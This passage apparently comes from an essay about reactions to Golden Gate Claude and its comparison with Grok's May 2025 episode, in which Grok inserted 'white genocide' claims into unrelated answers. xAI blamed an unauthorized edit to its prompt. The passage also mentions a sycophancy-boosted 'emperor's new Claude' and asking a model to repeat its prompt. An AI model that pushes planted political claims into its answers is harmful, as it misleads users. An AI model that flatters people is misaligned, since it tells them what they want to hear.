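Scott Alexander's short item in Astral Codex Ten combined the two main moods of the coverage, amusement and unease. He called Golden Gate Claude the most fun AI news of the month, then pointed to "kind of scary moments" when the model seemed to have flashes of insight and to be "realizing" that something was wrong. He put "realizing" in quotation marks and wrote only that the paper claimed great progress, so he did not commit himself to either claim.

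### A name for any fixated chatbot

People quickly began modeling other names on "Golden Gate Claude". On the podcast, Batson spoke of a hypothetical "scam email Claude" and called the version with the sycophancy feature turned up "emperor's new Claude". Roon wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz collected, that advanced AI should be like Golden Gate Claude, with strange obsessions and a voice like creaking metal or ocean wind, while remaining extremely capable. Roon was using the name for an appealing kind of personality, which has little to do with features.

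People also began to mention Golden Gate Claude when other chatbots showed unexpected fixations. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about unrelated things. Some users saw a similarity and thought someone had boosted a feature in a commercial product to influence political discussion.

Grok's behavior was similar, but xAI gave a different cause. The company said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. If that is correct, Grok was following an instruction in its prompt, which Anthropic had said Golden Gate Claude was not doing. Editing a prompt takes minutes and requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so a prompt change was always the more likely explanation for a sudden change in a live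 product.

Users could hardly have told an altered prompt from a clamped feature by the replies alone, because either one, if strong enough, can push one subject into every answer. They could have asked Grok for its instructions, because a model may repeat an altered prompt, while clamping adds no such text to repeat.
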